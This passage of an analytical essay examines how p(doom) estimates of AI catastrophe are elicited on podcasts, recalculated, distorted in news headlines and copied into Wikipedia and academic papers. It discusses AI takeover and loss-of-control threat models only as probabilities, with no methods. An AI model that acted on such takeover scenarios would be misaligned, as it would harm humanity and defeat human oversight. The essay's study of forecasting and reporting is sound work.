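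Once a guest has given a number, the conversation turns to the reasons for it. Shapira sorts objections to AI doom into eleven claims, which he calls stops on the "Doom Train". Guests get off at a claim they accept, or ride to the end if they reject all eleven. When the writer Noah Smith argued that the most intelligent societies don't want to kill anybody, Shapira classed this as "intelligence yields moral goodness". His standard reply to that claim is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an extremely intelligent mind can have any values, including terrible ones.

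In February 2026, Shapira asked the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, for a wild guess at his p(doom) and told him he could be off by a factor of ten (*Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*). Destiny asked whether doom meant general AI destroying the entire planet. Shapira said the definition varied, but roughly it meant permanently extinguishing humanity's future. Destiny then asked what period the question covered and whether it meant doom from AI alone. Shapira told him he could take it wherever he wanted.

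Destiny defined the outcomes himself, giving less than 1% for human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years and less than 5% for a disaster that killed more than 90% of humanity. About an hour later Shapira asked him for the probability of AI doom in the next twenty years, and he said 5%.

It is hard to say how far he had moved. If "doom" still meant extinction, his estimate had at least quintupled, because the earlier 1% covered extinction from any cause within a hundred years, while the later 5% covered only extinction by AI within twenty. The real increase would be larger. Spread evenly over a century, 1% comes to about 0.2% per twenty years, and 5% is 25 times that. But if by the end he was thinking of something more like mass death, the number had barely changed, though the period had shrunk from a hundred years to twenty.

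Shapira also asked Destiny why he wasn't giving doom at least one percent after coming so far on the train. Destiny put the chance that people would keep control of AI smarter than themselves at 90%. He explained that he has to be optimistic about the human race because he is human, which is a decent reason to hope but isn't evidence about AI.

### What the question does to the answer

Episode titles give the number without defining doom. Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) features David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic. Four months later, he put doom by 2100 at 70 to 80% on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where the term meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. Duvenaud's main worry is that people will gradually lose control of the future even if AI systems do what their operators want, but someone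 who sees only "85%" will probably imagine machines killing everybody.

Shapira is open about why credentials matter to him. He told one guest that when an eminent professor agrees with the argument for doom, the show gains "borrowed credibility", because the claim came from the professor rather than the host.

The titles also highlight guests who change their minds. One Doom Debates listing describes a Nobel Prize winner as "SWAYED" by Shapira's argument, and the title of Destiny's episode mentions his revision. Yet Shapira's *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* includes a chapter on why guests never change their minds, apart from "the one who did". Someone who only browsed the titles would think that talking to Shapira raises guests' p(doom) far more often than that chapter suggests.

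Interviewers may also influence answers through anchoring, though this is unproven. Psychologists use the term for their finding that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just heard. Fridman mentioned 10% before asking for an estimate, as Derbyshire did with Hinton on *Newsnight*. But a guest who gives the same number as the host may simply agree, and Hinton had already given 10% in 2023. To measure anchoring, hosts would have to reveal their own figure to a randomly chosen half of their guests and withhold it from the rest. No host seems to have tried this.

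Shapira usually lets the guest answer first, which is better practice. But guests who regularly listen to his show will already know that he says 50%, and may know that he considers 10% to 90% the "sane zone". This probably affects some of their answers.

Spoken answers are nearly always round numbers. Fridman says 10%, Shapira 50%, and Destiny 5%. Presumably people who have to answer on the spot choose from a few familiar percentages, though nobody can know what they would have said with more time. Rounding matters much more near the bottom of the scale than near the middle, since somebody who believes 3% and says 5% has raised the figure by two-thirds.

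### A listener does the sum

Shapira defends asking for a number because it quickly shows where people disagree. If a guest says 1% and the host says 50%, they know within seconds that they have something to argue about. He adds that comparing episodes shows that people on the same side disagree about why they are right, and he nearly named the show Doom Train because he thought the debate had more than two sides. The economist Robin Hanson kept his p(doom) below 1% throughout their debate, but in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira says they uncovered some of the points their disagreement depended on.

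The best test of this defence comes from Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. After debating Shapira at a conference in June 2025, he assigned his own probability to each of the eleven claims, working alone, and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum. He admitted that until then his p(doom) had come mostly from "vibes".

| Claim | Robins's chance that it is true, June 2025 |
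|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (he took this to mean by 2040) | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Greater intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| The process of developing AI is safe | 20% |
| Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | Counted with the claim above |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can solve superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent AI | 20% |
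| Once they solve it, there will be peace | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% |
| Predicting AI doom is bad reasoning | True, but mostly irrelevant |

The obvious next step is to multiply together the chances that each claim is false:

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.99 ≈ 3.7%.

But this is wrong, because the claim about peace is reassuring only if people have already solved superalignment. Robins instead drew a flowchart using the same inputs and got 30.63%, about eight times as high.

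People can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into a long chain of steps and doubting each one a little. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to under 3%. Shapira raised this objection, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, to a calculation by the blogger Matthew Adelstein in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira concedes that his own train isn't rigorous either. The stops aren't independent, and he suspects that a proper model would need 11,000 of them.

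Robins thought 30.63% was too high, so he multiplied it by three more factors. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) mostly expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276, or 2.76%.

Robins called his three factors Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% is equivalent to odds of about 0.442 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09, the product of the three factors, gives 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The correction is small compared with the guesswork in the inputs, but two decimal places suggest a precision the method doesn't have. Robins also said he had believed something between 1% and 5% before he started, and told readers to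 be suspicious when someone's long calculation confirms what that person already thought.

By the time Robins appeared on the show in July 2025, he had raised the estimate based on the eleven claims to about 37.5%, and his final figure was around 3%. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, they spent about ten minutes on whether intelligence makes a mind good. Robins put the probability that it does at 30%, and Shapira put it at 2%. After Shapira brought up clever psychopaths, Robins said he could perhaps come down to 20% or even 15%. Even accepting Shapira's 2% would have multiplied Robins's final figure by at most 0.98/0.70 = 1.4, raising it from about 3% to a little over 4%.

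The extra factors mattered far more, because together they had divided Robins's estimate by eleven. Without them he was at about 38% and Shapira at 50%, so they nearly agreed about AI. They mainly disagreed about how far to defer to other people, which is also roughly how Hinton's two figures differ. This was clear only from the list of claims and half an hour of argument about the adjustments, not from the final figures of 3% and 50%.

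Shapira read out warnings from former national security officials, and Robins weakened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. That gave 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 8.4%, and he announced 8%. Shapira said this was like going from 50% to more than 90%, but the odds had risen a little less than threefold, which would take 50% to about 74%. Shapira still placed Robins in the sane zone, allowing for a margin of error.

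Some guests may raise their figures out of politeness and quietly lower them again afterwards. Robins didn't. A year later Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called his old adjustments "completely wrong" and dropped two of the three. He kept the superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gave them 60% of the weight:

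0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

This average mixes two events, since AI could kill a tenth of humanity without causing doom as he defines it. The 42.22% is his new estimate from the eleven claims, less than five percentage points higher than his previous one. The old method would have turned it into a headline figure of 3.8%, so nearly all of the rise in his headline figure came from a change in how much he deferred to others.

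## From answer to headline: what reporting removes

Robins could explain every step behind his 17.42% because he published it himself. Heads of AI labs and well-known researchers mostly give their figures aloud, and a reporter then has to reduce a hedged, rambling answer to a sentence and a headline.

Nobody seems to have measured how much meaning p(doom) estimates lose when they are reported. A content analysis could do this by taking a random sample of articles that report someone's p(doom), comparing each with the original remark, and counting how often the outcome, time horizon or conditions changed. For now, the evidence is a set of individual cases. People tend to notice a case because something went wrong in it, so the cases can show that an error happens but not how common it is.

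### What goes missing

Reporting can make the outcome sound worse or milder than the speaker did. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined the figure he had been asked for as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the same 25% to job losses and security risks.

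Reporting can remove a time horizon or change it. The CBS News headline omitted Hubinger's ten years. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his horizon correctly in the text, but the summary above it shortens this to "this decade", which leaves about four years. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* lengthened a horizon. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, had written about extinction "by the end of the decade", and NDTV Profit changed this to "within the next decade".

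A forecast's conditions are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. Christiano once gave a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline of Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance* (2023) left out the condition about human-level AI.

Reporting can also attribute an employee's personal view to the employer. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but the next day Axios's one-line description of its explainer began "After Anthropic's warning". That wording suggests the company's leaders had agreed on a message, when one employee had posted his own opinion.

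Headlines tend to drop the lower end of a range. Al-Sibai quoted Christiano's full range of 10 to 20%, but the headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the upper figure.

Sometimes the number survives and the speaker doesn't. In a PBS interview carried by OPB, the presenter seems to credit Hubinger's 10% to Coxon.

### Paul Christiano's 50%

Christiano gave two figures on the Bankless podcast in late April 2023. One was a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or even most people die. The other was higher and vaguer, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level (Fortune, 2023).

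On 27 April he published a blog post that answered several versions of the question separately. He said in the comments that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from still smarter AI that those systems build |
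| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures |

His figures for a takeover and for mass death are nearly the same, but the two events overlap only in the 11% where a takeover kills most people. The chance of one or the other is 31%, which is 22% for a takeover plus 9% for mass death without one. He reached 46% by adding 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

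Christiano put the probability of an irreversibly ruined future at 46%, which includes a 20% chance that most humans die. In the other 26 percentage points, more than half of the total, most humans are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. His figure for extinction would presumably be lower than 20%, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

He warned readers to treat the numbers as having 0.5 significant figures, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The figures also allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. He told a commenter that the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning.

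Even readers used to such estimates had trouble following Christiano's. One commenter, whose own figure was 80 to 90%, had thought Christiano was closer to 20% than to 50%. Others drew diagrams to work out how his numbers overlapped.

The headlines came six days after the post. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, covered the podcast for the Independent. He wrote that the 50/50 chance applies once AI reaches and surpasses human cognitive ability, but the headline omits this condition, and he left out the 10 to 20%. He introduced the figure by saying Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity", so most readers would take "doom" to mean that. Christiano had put the chance of most humans dying at 20%, so 50% overstates his odds of everyone dying by a factor of at least two and a half.

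The article includes the remark that best explains the gap between Christiano's two spoken figures. He said that if you expect change to accelerate, "a lot of things may feel like AI problems" because they happen very soon after people build AI. A war or a dystopia could therefore count towards his 50% even if no AI system ever took over. But without the 10 to 20% figure next to the remark, readers have no reason to see that it explains a gap between two estimates.

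Leaving out the condition that human-level AI arrives probably did less harm than being vague about the outcome. Someone who thinks human-level AI is almost certain to arrive would give nearly the same number with or without the condition.

The "ChatGPT creator" label is also misleading, though it has some basis. Christiano was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and ran its work on aligning language models. He was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT, but Christiano had left well before its release in November 2022. A reader who sees "ChatGPT creator" will probably imagine somebody who runs the product or has seen something alarming inside it. Business Insider used the more accurate "Ex-OpenAI researcher" but illustrated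 its article with a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

TechRadar then cited Business Insider's version as the source for a story about a researcher "involved in the creation of ChatGPT" who saw about a 50% chance of doom. The Ghanaian Times article *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* has the same text, but a subheading there gives the odds as 50/50 when AI systems reach human level.

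The number that reached the public depended on which part of the interview a reporter quoted. Al-Sibai reported 20% and other outlets reported 50% from the same conversation. Her figure is closer to Christiano's written estimates of 22% for a takeover and 11% for a takeover that kills most people. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* had listed him at 10 to 20%. Anyone who saw that list and then the Independent's headline in May would have thought his estimate had more than doubled, although he had just repeated the 10 to 20% on the podcast.

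### Dario Amodei's 25%

Amodei gave his best-known estimate in 2023 on the Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast. He said there was a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His estimate included people and states misusing AI as well as AI systems going wrong by themselves. Such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, and he doesn't seem to have published a breakdown that would let readers work out his odds of extinction.

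In mid-2025 eWeek reported Amodei's range correctly but credited it to "an interview with podcaster Liron Shapira". This looks like a mistake, since Shapira didn't start Doom Debates until 2024 and no interview between him and Amodei seems to exist. Perhaps Shapira had quoted the figure and the reporter took him for the interviewer. The error is small, but a reader who searched Shapira's episodes for Amodei's definition of the number wouldn't find it.

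The 25% comes from an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

Those two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is just all right. Either Amodei was speaking loosely, or "really, really badly" covers every future that isn't wonderful. In both cases, the 25% isn't an estimate of extinction. Axios should have left Amodei's words as they were, because he objected to the term "p(doom)" and chose his own, although VandeHei had asked for a p(doom) and plenty of people use that to mean everyone dying.

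Axios also reported that he had previously given a p(doom) of 25% on the record. If this refers to the Bartlett interview, his earlier answer was 10 to 25%, and leaving out the lower end makes his two answers look identical. The 2025 figure is at the top of the earlier range, so he may have grown more worried, or he may have picked a single number because VandeHei asked for one.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* kept Amodei's words in the headline but changed them to a "society-ending disaster" in its first paragraph. Further down, the writer explained that Amodei meant a mixture of existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, which is quite close to what he had told Bartlett. The article then compared his estimate to a one-in-four chance of your car exploding every time you turn the key. That risk compounds, leaving only a 0.75¹⁰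 ≈ 6% chance of surviving ten starts, whereas Amodei's estimate applied once, to how the whole future of AI turns out.

Windows Central made the figure milder in its headline, which applied it to job losses, and worse in its closing paragraphs, which gave a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei had discussed jobs in another part of the same interview, where he warned that white-collar work could disappear within one to five years and suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the disruption. He seemed to think such job losses were more than 25% likely, so the headline could leave readers thinking he was less worried about jobs than he is.

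A year later, reporters often quoted Amodei accurately but in a misleading context. In September 2026 Axios wrote that influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years, then listed Hinton's odds of extinction, Musk's figure, and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's position was about AI killing all humans, so a reader would naturally take all three numbers as odds of extinction.

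*How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer reprinted in the Hindustan Times, has the same problem. It describes how a loss of control could lead to extinction, then cites Amodei's 25% in answer to "Who really thinks this?" The Journal was right to count him among the people who take extinction seriously, but the 25% doesn't measure how likely he thinks extinction is.

Amodei has since backed away from such figures. On CNN that same month, Anderson Cooper asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction. According to NDTV Profit, he replied that he "used to talk in that way" because it easily expressed some chance of things going wrong that was "not all that high". Most people would call a one-in-four chance of disaster very high, so he and his audience may have understood the number differently.

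International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* gives more of Amodei's reasoning. He said a single percentage makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. In his view, the danger is very low on the right path, but on the wrong one it could be higher than the odds people were quoting.

An overall probability can still include both paths. Suppose the danger is 2% on the right path and 50% on the wrong one. Someone who thinks there is a 48% chance of taking the wrong path would get

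0.52 × 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.50 ≈ 0.25.

These inputs are invented, but they show how a 25% estimate can be mostly a prediction about how AI companies, including Amodei's, will behave. No headline about his 25% conveyed that, and reporters had little reason to suspect it until he talked about paths.

He also told Cooper that if development goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would again make things very likely to go wrong. So he was still counting bad outcomes that needn't involve human extinction.

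### Reports that kept the details

Some outlets did much better, often with the same material. Fortune correctly described Christiano as the former head of language model alignment on OpenAI's safety team and quoted his 50-50 estimate together with its condition. Its headline used his lower figure, a "10 or 20% chance" of AI conquering humanity. This fairly summarizes what he had said about a takeover and keeps both ends of the range.

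Axios was more careful with Pichai than with Amodei. It quoted both Pichai's optimism and his statement to Fridman that the underlying risk was high. International Business Times ran a headline about Amodei's fears for humanity "this decade", but noted in its opening sentence that he didn't want to reduce the risk to a fixed number.

A headline can keep the details of an estimate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* continues with "in the next 10 years" and attributes the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher, not to Anthropic. That took only a few extra words because the researcher, Hubinger, had given one number for one event over one period. Christiano had given separate numbers for a takeover, for mass death and for a ruined future, so even a careful editor would have had to choose between them.

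## Lists and league tables of p(doom)

Compilers of p(doom) lists have the same problem as the editors who reported on Christiano, but with even less room, because each person gets one cell. The compilers collect quotations from podcasts, posts and articles and reduce each to a percentage. Other people then copy the percentages, often without checking the quotations.

Two of these lists, a table on Wikipedia and a page kept by the campaign group PauseAI, appear in academic papers. A list can also attract new entries. When Yampolskiy gave his p(doom) as 99.999999%, his post linked to PauseAI's page, and Wikipedia now cites that post for his entry.

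### Wikipedia's table

In early November 2026, Wikipedia's table had 39 rows in alphabetical order. Its columns held a name, a picture, a figure, a date, a description of the person and a reference. It had no column for the outcome, period or condition a figure referred to.

The article sets no rule for who qualifies, but in practice a person needs to be fairly well known and to have given a figure that an editor can cite. It lists Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, but also Destiny, Lina Khan, two technology journalists, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a software engineer who goes by "15". Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are both listed at ">0%", a figure almost nobody would dispute.

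The table puts definitions in footnotes, and only 13 of its 39 rows have a footnote that explains the figure. Four of those footnotes give a period for the catastrophe. Irving's adds that his 50% applies if someone creates superintelligence. The footnote for Grady Booch, a software engineer whose figure is about 0%, compares the probability of doom to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him.

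The footnotes help readers who open them, but they contain mistakes of their own. Christiano's footnote gives about a 20% chance of human extinction, but his 20% was the chance that most humans would die.

Christiano's row is also out of date, since the 50% is from May 2023. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than anything he said in 2023, but it has no percentage, so an editor can't use it to update the column.

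### Three rows and their sources

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Wikipedia's table gives his p(doom) as about 5–50% and dates it 23 May 2025, but the source it cites is a LessWrong post from 2011. The 2025 date is when an editor retrieved the post. The row for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to have the same error, but there the two dates are only two days apart.

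Legg's answer comes from a series of interviews about the risks of AI that Alexander Kruel started in 2011, collected in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. Kruel was more careful than most later interviewers, because he asked for P(negative consequences | badly done AI) and explained that "negative" meant human extinction.

Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but said extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year version he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He seems to have named two numbers to show how little he knew, but the table presents them as a range.

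His figure is conditional on someone having built AI badly, and it covers only the first year or so. Dropping the condition would lower it. If he had put the chance of people building human-level AI badly at 40%, for example, 5–50% would become 2–20%. Extending the period would raise it again, but his answer doesn't show by how much, so there is no simple way to convert it into a p(doom) for this century.

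Legg gave this estimate in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and Google had not yet bought it. A reader of the table will probably think that one of Google's most senior AI scientists gave it after ChatGPT came out. *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a profile on the New Zealand website NZEDGE, presents the same interview much better because it gives the year and explains what Kruel meant by "negative".

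Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has "10–90%" in his row, from an August 2022 post. The post was about nearcasting, a method he describes on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's and asks what would happen, rather than forecasting when it will arrive. In this case he imagined a company, Magma, with good reason to think it could build such an AI within a year.

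Karnofsky wrote that even this easier question was hard. He didn't have "much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" that an AI takeover would or wouldn't happen, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. He had noted on his blog that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ran from about 1% to about 99%, so he was objecting to people at both ends.

He had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 90%, so his own was somewhere in between, but it could have been 15% or 85%. Another of his posts, *Success without dignity*, says that things could go lots of different ways, that luck could be enough to avoid a takeover, and that every improvement helps the odds. Wikipedia's footnote quotes the remark about sympathy in full, so anyone who opens it can see that the cell is wrong.

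Jan Leike's row also has 10–90%, and in his case the range does describe his own opinion, although he was only agreeing with his interviewer's range. The row lists him as a researcher at Anthropic, but in 2023 he was at OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever led a team on aligning superintelligence.

The date in Leike's row, 12 July 2023, is doubtful. Wikipedia's list of references has no separate entry for him, and it gives the same date for the Fast Company article on p(doom) "scores", which came out on 7 December. Somebody probably read 7/12 with the month first. If so, the date in Leike's row is a garbled version of the day the magazine printed his range, not the day he gave it.

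### Copies in academic papers

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in exchange for faster economic growth from AI. They break p(doom) into four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it takes over, if it arrives.
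- p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, if it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that it can't correct its goals later, if they were right at first.

Doom can come from goals that are wrong at the start or from goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 0.5, this gives 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875, or about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner then choose inputs that roughly reproduce the figures on PauseAI's list. The result is a league table with Yudkowsky at the top and LeCun at the bottom. They call the 19% case, which corresponds to Bengio's 20%, "Radically Agnostic". They state that the inputs are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people in the table. That warning is needed because LeCun's row, which has a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and 1% for each later step, looks like a set of opinions he holds.

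The exercise only works if every figure refers to the event in the formula, and Christiano's doesn't. Growiec and Prettner list his p(doom) as about 50%. Their formula allows doom only after an AI takeover, so p(doom) can't be higher than the chance of a takeover, which Christiano put at 22%. They use "takeover" more broadly than he does, to include decisions that people hand over willingly, so his takeover estimate might be higher on their definition. But more than half of the 46% chance he gave of a ruined future came from failures that he didn't count as takeovers.

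They also write that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% in interviews. They give no source for Altman and leave him out of their table. He doesn't seem to have given that range in any interview, and Wikipedia's footnote for him quotes only "Big enough to take seriously." The range is exactly Amodei's, so perhaps they attributed it to Altman by mistake when they listed the three men together.

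These errors don't affect the paper's main result, because Growiec and Prettner work out how much risk would be tolerable, not how much there is. They find that even a low p(doom) would justify spending heavily on safety research.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps and uses Wikipedia's table to illustrate the one that expects extinction. It describes the table as listing the probabilities experts assign to "human extinction from losing control of ASI", but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, which covers existentially catastrophic outcomes from AI in general. The paper includes Amodei's 10–25%, although it notes that this estimate covers deliberate misuse, which needn't involve any loss of control.

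Hinton is listed at 50%, with a footnote to an interview by the journalist Jon Erlichman. Erlichman asked whether he was optimistic that humanity could find a good way forward, and Hinton said he was "kind of 50-50 on that". This answer doesn't imply a 50% chance that everyone dies, because things could go badly without killing everyone.

Here is how four people's views fared in the copying:

| Person | What he said | Wikipedia, November 2026 | Growiec and Prettner | Amadori and colleagues |
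|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% for a takeover, 20% for most humans dying, 46% for a ruined future | 50% | About 50% | 50% |
| Hinton | Over 50% on his own reading, 10–20% after weighing other people's | Both figures | About 50% | 50% |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% in the text, <0.01% in the table | 0% |
| Altman | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% | About 10–25% | Not listed |

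LeCun's small change from below 0.01% to zero is a change in the kind of belief he holds. By Bayes' rule, evidence can move a person who starts at 0.01% but not one who starts at exactly zero.

### The same percentage for different events

News outlets' shorter comparisons also mix estimates of different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gave Hinton's 10% estimate for human extinction, commented that not all estimates are that alarming, and then cited a study of more than 270 experts that put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10%. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people (about one in 8,000 of the world's population) or cost more than $100 billion, even with no deaths.

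The study appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks separately. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual, but the study gives no overall 10% estimate for AI. If those 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. They surely aren't independent, so 85% is probably too high, but the combined chance has to be more than 10%.

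A list of experts' views doesn't need a percentage for everyone. In its article on five experts, IBTimes Australia described Bengio's objections to models that could evade human control and left out his 2023 estimate of 20%. Readers learn more about his current views from that article than from his row on Wikipedia.

### Who never gets a row

Even if every cell were accurate, the table wouldn't be a fair sample of expert opinion. It includes only people who were asked for a p(doom), answered with a number and were prominent enough for an editor to add them. Most AI researchers are never asked. Someone who would answer 2% and say little more is also unlikely to be featured in an episode title.

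The table's figures are high, with 13 of the 39 rows at 50% or above. The median is 20%. This leaves out the two ">0%" cells, counts each range at its midpoint and uses Hinton's lower range.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% among researchers surveyed in October 2023. The commentator Richard Hanania gives a median of 10% for a December 2024 survey, though its question may have been worded differently.

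Some of the gap between the table and the surveys must arise because the table mixes answers to different questions, but who answers can also matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as the 2023 survey to people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper gives self-selection as a likely reason, along with a small change to the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

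Survey results can also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a case where two descriptions of advanced AI, one about labour and one about professions, produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart. Researchers could discover this because they knew exactly what each group had been asked.

A fixed question also lets other people put the same question to new respondents and compare the answers, which they could not do with Wikipedia's table. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 language models a question from the 2023 survey and compared their answers with those of 1,321 researchers.

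A list is good evidence for claims that need only one example. Hinton's row, once checked, is enough to refute the claim that no leading scientist takes extinction by AI seriously, as LeCun's is for the claim that every expert is worried. A list also attaches names to figures, unlike an anonymous survey. A voter might reasonably care more about Amodei's opinion than the median researcher's, since he runs a company that builds these systems.

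Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates can't be used to find out what experts typically think, or whether they are becoming more worried. Wikipedia could discourage readers from using it that way by adding columns for the outcome, period and condition of each estimate. Based on the current footnotes, 35 of the 39 cells in the period column would be empty.

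## P(doom) as a badge of identity

People also swap p(doom) figures in conversation, often to find out which side someone is on. In *The doom scale*, Nicole Levin describes a party at a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all work in technology. Levin, an executive at an AI start-up, had been in Silicon Valley for almost a year. She had heard people ask about p(doom) at so many gatherings that she compares the question to a remark about the weather.

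Diana, a product manager, said her P(doom) was 35 percent and that Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, was at about 60. Kevin had bought a Tesla that week, which made Diana wonder whether he really expected extinction. She also recited famous people's numbers, including 10 to 50 percent for Amodei, whose published range stops at 25. When somebody asked Levin for hers, she wondered whether "the end" meant the end of humanity, mass unemployment or an economic crisis. She settled on perhaps 20 percent, which she called relatively low and attributed to being an optimist by nature.

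Levin sorts the partygoers into two camps. Those with a high P(doom) expect the world to end within a decade, so they spend their money quickly and tell relatives not to save, while those with a low one expect AI to bring endless abundance and days at the beach. The Spectator similarly describes the first camp as arguing that there's no point in having children or planning far ahead. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither reports how many people think this way, so some of this may be caricature.

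Levin also says the numbers affect where billions of dollars of investment go. She contrasts Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion company with no product, with OpenAI, then worth over $300 billion. But an investor could back either company just to make money, and she names no investor who based that choice on a p(doom).

The two camps are usually called "doomers" and "accelerationists", but neither label corresponds neatly to a particular p(doom). Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* uses "doomers" to introduce interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. The label therefore covers Hinton's 10 to 20% as well as Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The same article describes another group, who think AI progress is overstated and often dismiss human-level AI as science fiction or a scam that distracts from present harms. They would presumably give a p(doom)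 as low as any accelerationist's, but they don't support the AI companies.

By 2024 the expression had reached people with no stake in the argument. In May that year the Australian rock band King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard announced a record label called p(doom) Records. According to Gizzhead's *Gizz announces new p(doom) record label* (2024), a fan site's report, the band formed it by merging its old label with its merchandise site. SPIN (2024) printed the name as "(p)doom Records", so the writer probably didn't recognise it as notation for a probability. The band presumably chose the name for its sound rather than to state an estimate.

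### Objections from people who share the worry

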